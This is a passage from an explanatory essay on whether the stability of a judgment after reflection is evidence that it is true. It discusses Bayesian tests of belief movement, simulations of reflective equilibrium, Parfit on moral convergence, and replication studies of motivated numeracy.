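| People divided | 50% | 28% | 31% | 71% | 51% |
| Most people wrong | 32% | 55% | 8% | 77% | 19% |

The students kept their answers about equally often on the easy syllogisms and the misleading ones. On the easy ones, an answer they kept after rethinking was more likely to be correct than a first answer. On the misleading ones, it was considerably less likely to be correct, because students who started with the right answer changed it more than half the time. Across all the syllogisms, the students kept 75% of their answers, and half of those were correct, almost exactly the same share as for first answers.

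The researchers chose to use equal numbers of each type, so that overall figure is not an estimate for everyday reasoning. The students also answered the second time immediately after the first, and may have kept some answers because they remembered them. Bajšanski and Žauhar point out that some of the changes may not reflect careful thought, since a person who happened to think of different considerations the second time would sometimes switch anyway.

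Koriat argues that confidence usually tracks accuracy because misleading questions are rare. Evolution and learning have adapted people to their surroundings, so most of what comes to mind about an ordinary question points towards the right answer. When Koriat picked pairs of European countries at random and asked which had the larger population or area, people were right nearly 80% of the time. It takes some effort to assemble a large set of general-knowledge questions that most people get wrong. For ordinary factual questions, then, the stability of an answer is probably evidence that it is correct, and it is sensible to trust an answer that keeps coming back.

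It has a limit, however, which a small extension of the model shows. Suppose that 80% of the questions a person faces are fair, so that 70% of her considerations favour the right answer, and 20% are misleading, so that 70% favour the wrong one. If she draws seven considerations each time, about 72% of her first answers will be correct. Among the answers she repeats on a second draw, 79% will be correct. However many more times she repeats an answer, that figure will never go above 80%, because she repeats the wrong answer to a misleading question as reliably as the right answer to a fair one.

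People show much the same pattern on questions that have no answer key. Koriat reports studies in which people repeatedly said whether they accepted statements such as "Every problem has a solution", or whether they favoured things such as capital punishment. They were more confident when they gave their usual response, and also more confident when they agreed with the majority. The woman in Cardiff may well feel surer of the lottery on days when she gives her usual verdict, and surer still if most people she knows would say the same. Whether that should reassure her depends on whether the lottery is a fair question or a misleading one, which is roughly what Street and her realist critics disagree about.

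### Changes of mind that nobody should be able to predict

Everything discussed so far requires someone to know the right answers. For questions like the lottery, it would be far more useful to have a test that could detect poor reasoning using only a record of a person's beliefs. Probability theory provides two possible tests.

The simpler of them uses the *martingale property*. If a person revises her beliefs rationally, following Bayes' theorem, the average of the beliefs she might hold after her next piece of evidence must equal the belief she holds now. Suppose the woman is 70% confident that the speed limit has reduced deaths. She expects a new study to raise her confidence to 90% if it is favourable and lower it to 40% if it is not. Then she must think there is a 60% chance that it will be favourable, because

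0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

If she thought a favourable result more likely than that, she would already have a reason to be more than 70% confident.

A rational person's possible changes in confidence must cancel out once she weights them by their probability. In this example a rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger. She cannot reasonably say, "I'm 70% sure now, and on balance I expect to be surer next month." People often put the idea less precisely, saying that a rational person cannot predict the direction of her next change of mind.

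A researcher can check this property across many beliefs without knowing which are true. In entrenchment, people who start out leaning towards a claim tend to move further towards it as they think more, and people who lean against it tend to move further away. Their starting points then predict their changes in belief, so something other than the evidence is driving those changes. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures entrenchment in language models by fitting a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the starting belief. The score is the slope of that line, which is ideally zero.

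### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a different test from the same property. Their intuition is that changing one's mind should go with learning something. A person whose opinion swings back and forth for months without becoming more settled is probably overreacting to the news, and one who becomes certain though their opinion hardly moves is probably underreacting to it.

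A belief's *movement* is the sum of the squares of its changes. Its *uncertainty* is the probability a person gives to a claim multiplied by the probability she gives to its being false. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero when she is certain. For a rational reasoner, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

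For example, before two fair coins are tossed, the chance that both will land heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the belief drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero after the second toss, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two totals are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

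The proof is short. If a belief goes from π to π′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals

(2π − 1)(π − π′).

The person knows the first factor in advance, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so the product also averages zero. The product is positive when a belief moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so a positive average in the test means that people drift back towards uncertainty more than they should.

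Augenblick and Rabin imagine a voter, Abigail, whose confidence that the Republicans will win an election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then down to 44%. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is about 0.21, and she is now slightly less certain than when she began. She could still be rational, because a rational person can receive conflicting news, but repeated large swings are hard to reconcile with rationality. If a rational person starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, there is less than a 5% chance that her total movement will exceed 2.69. Someone who drops from 50% to 10% and then swings between 10% and 90% four times has already passed that figure.

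The researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had estimated the chances of nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If the same is true of reflection on a judgment, stability would be weaker evidence of truth. Weak objections would too often overturn a correct judgment, raising *a*, and strong evidence would too seldom correct a mistaken one, keeping *b* low.

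### Beliefs that never move

Suppose a man is 90% confident that the hospital must give the bed to the younger patient, and he stays at 90% through every argument he hears. Because his confidence never changes, nobody can predict the direction of a change from where he started. If all his beliefs are like this one, the line that He and colleagues fit has a slope of exactly zero, which is the ideal score. His movement and the reduction in his uncertainty are both zero, so he also satisfies Augenblick and Rabin's equation. A man who has stopped listening would therefore get the same results as a careful reasoner who had heard nothing relevant.

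This is a gap in tests that might otherwise replace an answer key. The tests can detect people who overreact, and people who underreact but still grow more certain, because the underreactors' uncertainty falls further than their movement accounts for. When someone ignores the evidence completely, neither their beliefs nor their uncertainty changes, so there is no mismatch to measure. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge a related weakness, which is that a single record with very little movement is never enough to reject rationality, because a rational person's beliefs can also move very little. For example, if a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and many days pass without one, a rational observer's confidence rises to certainty in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. The test also misses every error in a change that starts from exactly 50%, because the factor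 2π − 1 is zero there.

Learning the truth exposes an immovable belief. If a person learns the answer and accepts it, her belief has to move to 100% or to zero, and for a rational reasoner the expected movement over the whole record equals the uncertainty she started with. Someone who is 90% confident starts with an uncertainty of 0.09. Suppose a woman holds a hundred claims about road schemes at 90%, never changes her confidence in any of them, and then learns that only half were true. Her average movement when she learns the answers is 0.41, more than four times the 0.09 expected of a rational reasoner.

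A single evaluation of the Welsh speed limit could not discredit her in this way, but a long enough series of evaluations could. No such evaluation will ever test the man's view about the hospital bed. He could hold a hundred moral verdicts at 90% confidence for the rest of his life and score perfectly on both tests, regardless of how many were correct.

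## Whether reflection from different starting points ends in the same place

If a man never changes his mind about the hospital bed, that is little evidence that his judgment is correct. It is stronger evidence when two people start on opposite sides and end up agreeing, because one of them has changed sides, so their starting convictions cannot fully explain the agreement.

### Agreement between people who began opposed

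Let *a* again be the chance that reflection spoils a correct answer and *b* the chance that it repairs a mistaken one. Suppose two people begin with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, reflect separately, and both end up answering yes. If yes is correct, one of them kept a correct answer and the other repaired a mistaken one. If yes is mistaken, one kept a mistaken answer and the other spoiled a correct one. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that yes is correct by

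*b*(1 − *a*) / [*a*(1 − *b*)].

For example, *a* could be 5% and *b* 30%, with yes and no equally likely to be correct beforehand. If one person starts with yes and keeps it, the probability that yes is correct rises from 50% to 58%. If two people start on opposite sides and both end with yes, it rises to 89%. But if *a* and *b* are equal, the probability stays at 50%, however strongly the two people disagreed at first.

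Lasting disagreement limits how reliable reflection can be. If 60% of careful people settle on the lottery and 40% reject it, and the question has one correct answer, then at most 60% of them are right. If they all agreed, that would not guarantee any minimum level of reliability, because they could all be wrong.

Convergence is encouraging for the evidential view, and conflicting endpoints are a serious problem for it because at most one of them can match an independent truth. For the constitutive view, conflicting endpoints raise the choice between accepting relativism and giving up on a correct answer. The coherence-only view gives no reason to expect convergence, except where people start from similar judgments.

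### A model small enough to work by hand

Nobody has taken thousands of people through a complete process of reflection to see where they end up. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, made a computer version possible by turning the method into a formal procedure. Each simulated person has commitments, which are sentences she accepts or rejects, and a theory, which is a set of principles. A fixed list of valid arguments connects the sentences. She chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given her theory, and continues until nothing changes. The score is

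*Z* = α<sub>A</sub>*A* + α<sub>S</sub>*S* + α<sub>F</sub>*F*,

where the three weights add up to 1. *A* is account, or how well the commitments match what the theory implies. *S* is systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply many sentences. *F* is faithfulness to the initial commitments.

Freivogel's *Virtuously Circular* (2023) gives the formulas. Each measure equals 1 − *x*², where *x* is a penalty:

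- For account, a commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts 1, and an implied sentence on which the person has no view counts 0.3. The total is divided by the number of sentences under discussion.
- For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
- For faithfulness, each initial commitment that the person has reversed or dropped counts 1, and the total is again divided by the number of sentences. New opinions cost nothing.

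Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the procedure with four sentences:

1. A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

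A woman begins by accepting three propositions. A fourth proposition, a principle, implies the first and third but contradicts the second. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Suppose she adopts the principle as her theory. It contradicts one of her commitments and implies one sentence she had no view on, so the penalty for account is (1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.325, and account (*A*) is 1 − 0.325² = 0.894. The other two measures are still 1, which gives a score of 0.942. She then reverses her verdict on diverting the trolley and accepts the principle as a commitment. This raises account to 1 and lowers faithfulness to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.938, and the score rises to 0.994. No other combination scores higher, and her theory now implies exactly what she believes. Freivogel calls this a full equilibrium.

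She could instead have kept her three judgments, used them as her theory, and rejected the principle. The table compares these options under Freivogel's main weights and under another set he tried: 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness. The scores are calculated from his formulas.

| Position | *A* | *S* | *F* | Score, main weights | Score, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
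| Adopts the principle, keeps her judgments | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Adopts the principle, reverses her trolley verdict | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | **0.994** | 0.973 |
| Keeps her three judgments as her theory | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | **0.975** |

With the second set of weights, she keeps her belief that the bystander may divert the trolley. Two people could therefore start with identical judgments, accept the same arguments, make no mistakes, and reach opposite verdicts, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about her first convictions. Freivogel compares the weights to exchange rates between the three goals. The model gives no reason to think that one rate leads to the truth more often than another.

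### How often simulated people agree

Freivogel ran the procedure on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each involving seven sentences, using two random collections of initial commitments for each set. About half of the 26,000 runs reached at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those reached only one. The others reached more than one because the procedure breaks ties at random, so even a single person with fixed weights could reach different equilibria.

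To measure agreement between people, he looked at the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium. The two equilibria were identical in 27% of these pairs. That is fairly high for random starting points, but a method that was supposed to find a single truth should produce agreement more often.

A looser test is whether two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibrium, 7% could do so before reflection and 31% could afterwards. Some of this increase only reflects people becoming consistent with themselves, because a random set of commitments that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other set. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible, because each person had adopted an attractively simple theory and the two theories contradicted each other.

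In a second set of simulations, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and they ended in only 22 different sets of commitments. At most 22 of the 870 simulated people could have finished where they started, so nearly all of them must have changed their commitments. This counts against the complaint that reflection leaves people where they began, although adding an opinion counts as a change here, just as reversing one does.

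Even so, in all 30 cases, every sentence appeared in at least one endpoint, and so did its negation. If the sentences had been about independent facts, a person could have reached full equilibrium while being wrong about any one of them. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium supports a limited pluralism, in which several positions can be justified but most cannot. That is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it gives less support to someone who wants to infer from her own equilibrium that her verdict is true.

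The amount of agreement depends heavily on the weights. When Freivogel raised the weight on systematicity to 0.55, 34% of pairs reached the same endpoint and there were typically 16 endpoints. When he lowered it to 0.10 and put 0.44 on faithfulness, 15% of pairs reached the same endpoint and there were typically 55. So a shared preference for simple theories produces much of the convergence. If Hayward is right that moral truth may not be simple, agreement reached this way is weak evidence of truth. The model also favors agreement by giving both members of each pair the same weights and list of arguments, which people who disagree about the lottery may not share.

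In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which every individual is certain to reach equilibrium. They still found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how its members deliberated.

### What happens to a bad starting judgment

Beisbart and colleagues argue that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments. The trolley example suggests how it could remove a bad judgment from a set of otherwise good ones. If the verdict on diverting the trolley is the bad one, a simple principle that fits the other two judgments leads the person to reject it.

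But the scores depend only on how the sentences are logically related. Suppose a man believes that a busy hospital must turn foreigners away and that foreigners must wait longer for a kidney, but also that a doctor may treat an injured foreign child before a citizen with a sprained wrist. A principle that citizens must always come first implies the first two judgments and contradicts the third. The arithmetic is the same as before, so with the main weights he reaches a score of 0.994 by giving up his one decent judgment. This is a numerical example of the garbage-in objection. DebateLab@KIT's summary of the model, also titled *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, explains that the procedure must always settle. Since it does so from good and bad starting points alike, an observer who knows only that someone's views have settled cannot tell whether she started from good ones or bad ones.

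The model leaves out several things that might help the man. It has no measure of how credible a commitment is apart from its fit with other commitments, and nobody in it observes the world, discovers a new argument or learns that other people disagree. All its inferences are deductive, so evidence cannot make a claim more probable without proving it. It also has only seven sentences, while a real application of the method that Freivogel mentions, to a principle about precaution, would need more than a hundred. Larger models could include more of this, but the sentences in his simulations have no content, so the results can measure agreement but not correctness.

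### Parfit's mountain

Derek Parfit, one of the realists whom Street criticised for trusting reflection, believed that real people would come to hold similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts and were free of distorting influences. He accepted that if careful people would still deeply disagree in these conditions, it would be hard for anyone to believe that they could recognise moral truths when so many others could not.

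Philosophers have thought about morality for centuries and still belong to rival schools, which is some evidence against convergence. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit tried to show that three of these schools disagree less than they seem to. Baumann (2018) summarises the argument in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*. Parfit's improved version of Kant's theory tells people to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. He argued that everyone has strong impartial reasons to want things to go as well as possible, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles that would make things go best, which are the ones a rule consequentialist recommends. These are probably also the only principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the test contractualists such as Scanlon use. Parfit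 concluded that Kantians, rule consequentialists and contractualists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

Parfit's step from Kant to consequentialism depends on his premise about impartial reasons. Someone who thinks that a mother may have decisive reason to save her own child, even if the outcome is worse, will reject that premise. Baumann reports that philosophers from all three traditions accused Parfit of misrepresenting their theories and of reaching agreement only through a bias towards one of the others. If they are right, the agreement reflects Parfit's own account of the three theories more than independent convergence among them.

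Baumann grants Parfit that the theories converge but objects that they would still disagree about *why* an act is wrong. A consequentialist would point to its results and a Kantian to whether everyone could will the principle behind it. He compares this to rival scientific theories that fit all the same observations, as Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy once did. The objection weakens Parfit's claim to have reconciled the theories more than the claim that their shared verdicts are correct, since theories can be right that an act is wrong while disagreeing about the reason. Parfit did not spell out the shared principles in enough detail to settle the lottery case.

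Critics have also asked why only actual disagreement should matter. We can easily imagine a perfectly consistent person who cares about pain on every day except Tuesday. If his reflection could end there, they ask, why does it matter whether he exists? Parfit replied that the mere possibility of disagreement is a much weaker challenge than deep actual disagreement. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) objects that he gave no argument for this, and asks what new evidence we could gain from the fact that people actually hold a view.

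One answer is that real people show how often human reflection reaches a given conclusion, whereas an imaginary person, such as the man in Toronto, shows only that a position is consistent. The Canadians who preferred to give the bed to the younger patient are real, although nobody has put them through anything close to ideal reflection. This distinction helps Parfit if the question is how reliable *human* reflection is, but it doesn't help him explain why human starting points should be better than those of the man who ignores Tuesdays.

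### More than one ideal self

On one view, closely related to the constitutive view, what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of her would value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that there are many ways to idealise even a single person, and they may produce versions of her who value different things.

One proposal is to give the woman in Cardiff all the relevant information, but the order in which she receives it might matter. She could read an economist on years of life saved before or after an old man's account of being refused treatment, and whichever she reads first might shape how she takes the second. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing, while her later self regards it as an insight. On the view he is examining, no independent truth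 can settle which of them is right. A mind large enough to know everything might also value things that the woman in Cardiff could not understand.

A person's present preferences about how to reflect may not settle which procedure she should use, because they may conflict or be foolish. For example, she might prefer never to hear anything that threatened her religion. If she leaves the choice to her idealised self, she first has to know which idealised self should choose. Her approval of the procedure afterwards isn't enough to justify it either, since a process that turned her into a fanatic would probably also make her grateful for it.

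Carlsmith accepts that the different versions of her might still converge, or at least overlap. Hardly any plausible version would want to torture cats, even if they disagreed about much else. This suggests testing whether a judgment would survive many courses of reflection, which is more demanding than surviving one. Her belief that the hospital should not auction the bed might well pass this test, but her preference for a lottery over giving the bed to the younger patient could easily depend on how she reflected.

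Parfit can reply that the right conditions are those in which people recognise moral truths most reliably, but nobody knows the correct answers to questions like the lottery well enough to check which conditions those are. Convergence across many kinds of reflection would avoid that difficulty. Michael Smith, like Parfit, is optimistic about convergence, but Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith gave no adequate reason to expect it among fully rational people.

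### When agreement has another cause

Smith also appealed to history, as Hassan explains in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. Smith argued that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, for example on slavery and women's rights, and that the best explanation is that people were discovering moral truths. Hassan grants the trend for the sake of argument but not the explanation. He cites Bernard Williams, who thought that people might well come to agree in ethics as they do in science. Williams held that the best explanation of agreement in science can be that the world is as scientists say, but he saw no hope of explaining agreement in ethics this way.

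Hassan offers several other explanations. A speaker may win people over by eloquence or good looks, or people may be afraid to stand out. In Muzafer Sherif's experiments in the 1930s, individuals watched a spot of light in a dark room and at first gave very different estimates of how far it moved. When they gave their estimates in front of a group, the estimates drew together. The light was not moving, so the group had converged on a mistake.

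Power can also produce agreement. When one people occupies another's land, the occupiers may control the schools and dismiss the testimony of the people living there. After a few generations both groups may hold the same moral views because the occupied group lost the means to maintain its own. An observer who knew only that the groups started with very different views and now agree would find the agreement impressive.

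Suppose yes is the respectable answer, nobody who starts with yes gives it up, and 30% of those who start with no eventually switch to yes. If social pressure causes the switch, the rate is the same whether or not yes is correct. By the formula for opposed starting points, two people who start with opposite answers then have a 30% chance of agreeing on yes in either case, so their agreement is no evidence that yes is correct.

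The more two people's judgments depend on a shared source, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If they judge independently, they are right 84% of the time when they agree. If they both repeat what the same teacher told them on half of all questions, and the teacher is also right 70% of the time, that figure falls to 75%. If they always repeat the teacher, it falls to 70%, the same as for the teacher alone. Two language models trained on much of the same text may be in a similar position, since an error that is common in the text can appear in both models' answers.

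Shared influences do not make agreement worthless, because people can also agree after seeing the same good evidence. Everyone who checks the Welsh collision records should find the same fall, because they are all reading the same records. Agreement counts for less when the shared influence would have pushed people towards the same answer even if that answer had been wrong. So if the man in Toronto changes his mind about the lottery, it helps to know whether he found a flaw in his argument about years of life or moved to Cardiff and grew tired of disagreeing with the people around him.

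## Whether ability and further thought correct people's judgments or harden them

If the man in Toronto is unusually good at reasoning, he should be better at finding flaws in his argument about years of life, but also better at finding ways around them. Psychologists disagree about which effect is stronger. If clever people mostly use their ability to defend what they already believe, the judgments they hold after reflection deserve no more trust than anyone else's, and perhaps less.

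### A table that misleads at first glance

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran the experiment that started much of this debate. They measured the numeracy of 1,111 Americans, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and showed each of them the results of one invented study. One version was about a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
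|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Patients did worse with the cream. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) work through the same table in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* and show that 74.8% of users improved (223 of 298), compared with 83.6% of non-users (107 of 128). Two quick comparisons wrongly suggest that the cream works. Far more users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better, but there were also more users than non-users overall.

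Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. For some participants, they swapped the column headings so that the data showed the cream to be effective. Across the experiment, 59% of people answered wrongly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the skin cream, even the more numerate half were right only 48% of the time, although the most numerate tenth were right 75% of the time.

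Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities. One row was for cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and the other for cities that had not, and the columns showed how many cities had seen crime fall or rise. Again there were two versions, one linking the ban to less crime and the other to more.

Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin-cream table. On guns, liberal Democrats did better when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it was that the ban increased crime. The surprise was what numeracy added. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who got seven questions right on the numeracy test with people who got three right:

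| Gain in accuracy from higher numeracy | Answer suited their politics | Answer went against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |

The gains in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. As a result, people whose politics the data favoured outperformed people whose politics it contradicted by 25 points among the less numerate and by 45 points among the more numerate.

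Kahan and colleagues' explanation is known as motivated numeracy. When a shortcut gives a numerate person an answer she likes, she has no reason to check it, so she gets the problem wrong. When it gives her an answer she dislikes, she looks harder, does the division and discovers the mistake. A less numerate person might be just as keen to escape the unwelcome answer, but doesn't know how. On this account, the numerate person's preferences affect when she does the arithmetic, not how she does it. Kahan and colleagues even consider this rational for her, since one citizen's opinion of gun laws has almost no effect on crime, whereas she could lose friends for holding the wrong opinion.

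If they are right, a conclusion that survives reflection deserves more trust when the person wanted to reject it than when she was glad to reach it. Suppose that 60% of first answers are correct, and that reflection leads people to abandon 5% of these, whether they like them or not. Suppose it also corrects half of the mistaken answers they dislike but only a tenth of the mistaken answers they like. Among the answers that survive, 74% of the disliked ones will be correct, compared with 61% of the liked ones.

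Each participant read one table and answered once, so the experiment could not measure *a*, the chance that reflection turns a correct answer into a mistaken one, or *b*, the chance that it corrects a mistaken one. It compared people who are inclined to think carefully about numbers with people who are not, and those two groups may differ in many other ways.

### Larger samples and more topics

The central result was also less certain than its fame suggests. The difference between the two partisan gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been quite small. Connor and colleagues list four earlier reports of successful replications. One, by two of the original researchers, tested 1,596 people. Another, by a different team, found the effect in Australia with a table about climate change. Connor and colleagues asked 746 people, most of them British, about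 a strict immigration policy and its effect on radicalisation. Participants' answers followed their politics, but the more numerate were no more polarised than the rest. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants, so with fewer than half that number they could have missed a modest effect.

Kahan and Ellen Peters, another of the original researchers, argued that failed replications might be due to small samples of people who were easy to recruit. To address this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. The new study used the numbers from the original table but assigned each person one of five topics: gun control, health care,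 illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. The difference between the two cases (the interaction) was 0.002 (*p* = 0.94). On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them and the more numerate half only 2 points, which is the opposite of the original pattern, although this difference could be chance. Taxation came closest to the original pattern, but not to a statistically significant degree either.

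This is the strongest single test of motivated numeracy, and the effect failed it. Other evidence is less clear. Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021, but later researchers disagree about its outcome. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on the replication, say in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* that it did not reproduce the original finding. Stagnaro and colleagues count it among the mixed results. In their own Swedish experiment, Strömbäck and colleagues found that more numerate people were less biased about the effect of refugees on crime but more biased about the effect of gender quotas on company profits. Any general effect of ability on bias seems small enough for the choice of topic to reverse it.

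Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, used a design that separates bias from error. Their British participants each read two invented studies, one showing that stricter regulations reduced carbon dioxide emissions and the other showing that they increased them. Someone who misreads tables in general may give the same answer to both, while someone whose mistakes come from her opinions will lean towards the answer she favours. Numerate participants were better at telling the two studies apart, but numeracy was not related to how strongly people's attitudes influenced their answers. This last finding comes from the paper's second study, which had 1,198 participants, because the first, with 556, was inconclusive on the point.

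Researchers have found much the same with measures other than numeracy. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people in the UK and tested how readily the participants checked an intuitive answer before accepting it. The relation between this habit and bias was probably small, and on political topics, reflective people were more likely to be less biased than more biased. Even when Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, asked Americans to assess arguments about climate change in a partisan way, people who scored higher on reasoning tests were, if anything, less polarised.

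People read political evidence more accurately when it supports their side, and this bias has held up in several countries and on many topics. Ability makes people more accurate overall, but it neither clearly magnifies the bias nor removes it. A numerate Democrat's reading of a table about guns therefore deserves more trust than a less numerate Democrat's, though less so when it is the reading Democrats hope for. None of these comparisons gives a value for *a* or *b*.

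### Loyalty or prior belief

Americans' politics affects both what they would like to be true about gun laws and what they already believe about them. The original experiment measured participants' politics but could not separate these two influences. Someone who has read several studies in which bans reduced crime has good reason to be surprised by a table that shows the opposite, and to check the arithmetic behind it. More numerate people may rely more on what they already know, so the original pattern could appear even if nobody was protecting their standing with friends.

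One unexpected result in the original data fits this account. People with average politics and average numeracy were 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed crime rising after a ban than when it showed crime falling. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, that expectation pulled Democrats' and Republicans' answers in the same direction.

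When Stagnaro and colleagues put both influences in the same model, people were about 8 points more accurate if the answer suited their political identity and another 6 points more accurate if it agreed with what they already believed about the topic. Numeracy did not appreciably change either figure. By contrast, in a study of 1,000 American adults, *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) found motivated numeracy when they classified people by their prior attitude to gun control, but not by political identity. This suggests that numerate people may sometimes rely on their expectations, although the larger and more representative study by Stagnaro and colleagues does not support this.

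Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* that participants who misread the table because of their prior beliefs still made a mistake, since they were asked what the numbers in the table showed, not what was true of the world. That seems right for scoring their answers, though some participants may have thought the question was about the world. For judging stability, the source of the error matters less than whether a second look removes it.

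### The same table twice

More time does not seem to be enough to correct people's judgments. Strömbäck and colleagues randomly assigned roughly 1,200 participants to read tables with either a 45-second limit per table or no limit. Participants who identified more as Swedes than as world citizens were 14 points less likely to read correctly that crime had fallen in places that took in refugees. Those who valued equality over free choice in hiring were 13 points less likely to see that companies with gender quotas had done worse. Time pressure changed neither bias. However, people without a limit typically spent only 56 seconds on a table, versus 32 seconds for the others, so the study tested less than half a minute of extra thought. It also bears on neither *a* nor *b*, because different people answered under each condition.

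Gustafsson and colleagues came closer to measuring the two rates by showing people the same table twice. Their British participants read either the skin-cream problem or an invented study of whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms had increased support for Islamic extremism in German towns. In one version, support had risen in 181 of the 242 towns with generous rules (75%) and in 87 of the 104 other towns (84%), so the group with the much larger count had the lower percentage.

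At the second showing, participants in one experiment also read a paragraph explaining the calculation and giving the results, while those in another experiment saw the percentages printed in the table. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which asks about topics such as tradition and the punishment of crime. This table gives the share of correct answers about the prayer rooms at the first and second showing. The second figure for the written explanation is calculated from the paper's averages.

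| Help at the second showing | Participants | When the answer suited their views | When it went against their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | More authoritarian | 54%, then 56% | 31%, then 47% |
| Written explanation | Less authoritarian | 71%, then 75% | 52%, then 61% |
| Percentages in the table | More authoritarian | 64%, then 64% | 31%, then 62% |
| Percentages in the table | Less authoritarian | 66%, then 87% | 47%, then 74% |

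The bias shrank with the written explanation, but not by enough to rule out chance. When the table included percentages, the bias shrank substantially, and it almost disappeared among the more authoritarian participants. Each pair of figures came from only about 40 people, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

Both kinds of help contained the same percentages, but participants who received the written explanation had to find them in a paragraph and work out which ones to compare. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many didn't bother to read it. If so, people relied on their politics when they hadn't compared the percentages, but their politics wasn't strong enough to make them deny a plain comparison between two numbers.

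The paper reports group accuracy rather than individual changes of mind, so its figures only set limits on *a* and *b*. Across both topics, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 71.9% when participants saw the percentages, so they must have corrected at least 43% of their mistaken answers. With the written explanation, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 63.3%, so they must have corrected at least 21%. Because slightly more than half of the first answers were correct in both experiments, accuracy could have risen only if *b* was greater than *a*. In these experiments, then, the stability of an answer was evidence that it was correct. Of the answers that people kept after seeing the percentages, at least 64% were correct, compared with 51% of all first answers.

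Nobody in either experiment saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again rather than from the explanation or the percentages. Gustafsson and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have kept a wrong answer to appear consistent. If so, *b* would have been higher among people who had not already committed to an answer.

In their first experiment, highly numerate people answered 88.5% of the skin-cream problems correctly but only 68.3% of the prayer-room problems. The least numerate did about equally badly on both. The researchers found no sign that numerate people were more one-sided about prayer rooms. The political topic seems to have made numerate people less likely to use their ability, whichever answer was correct.

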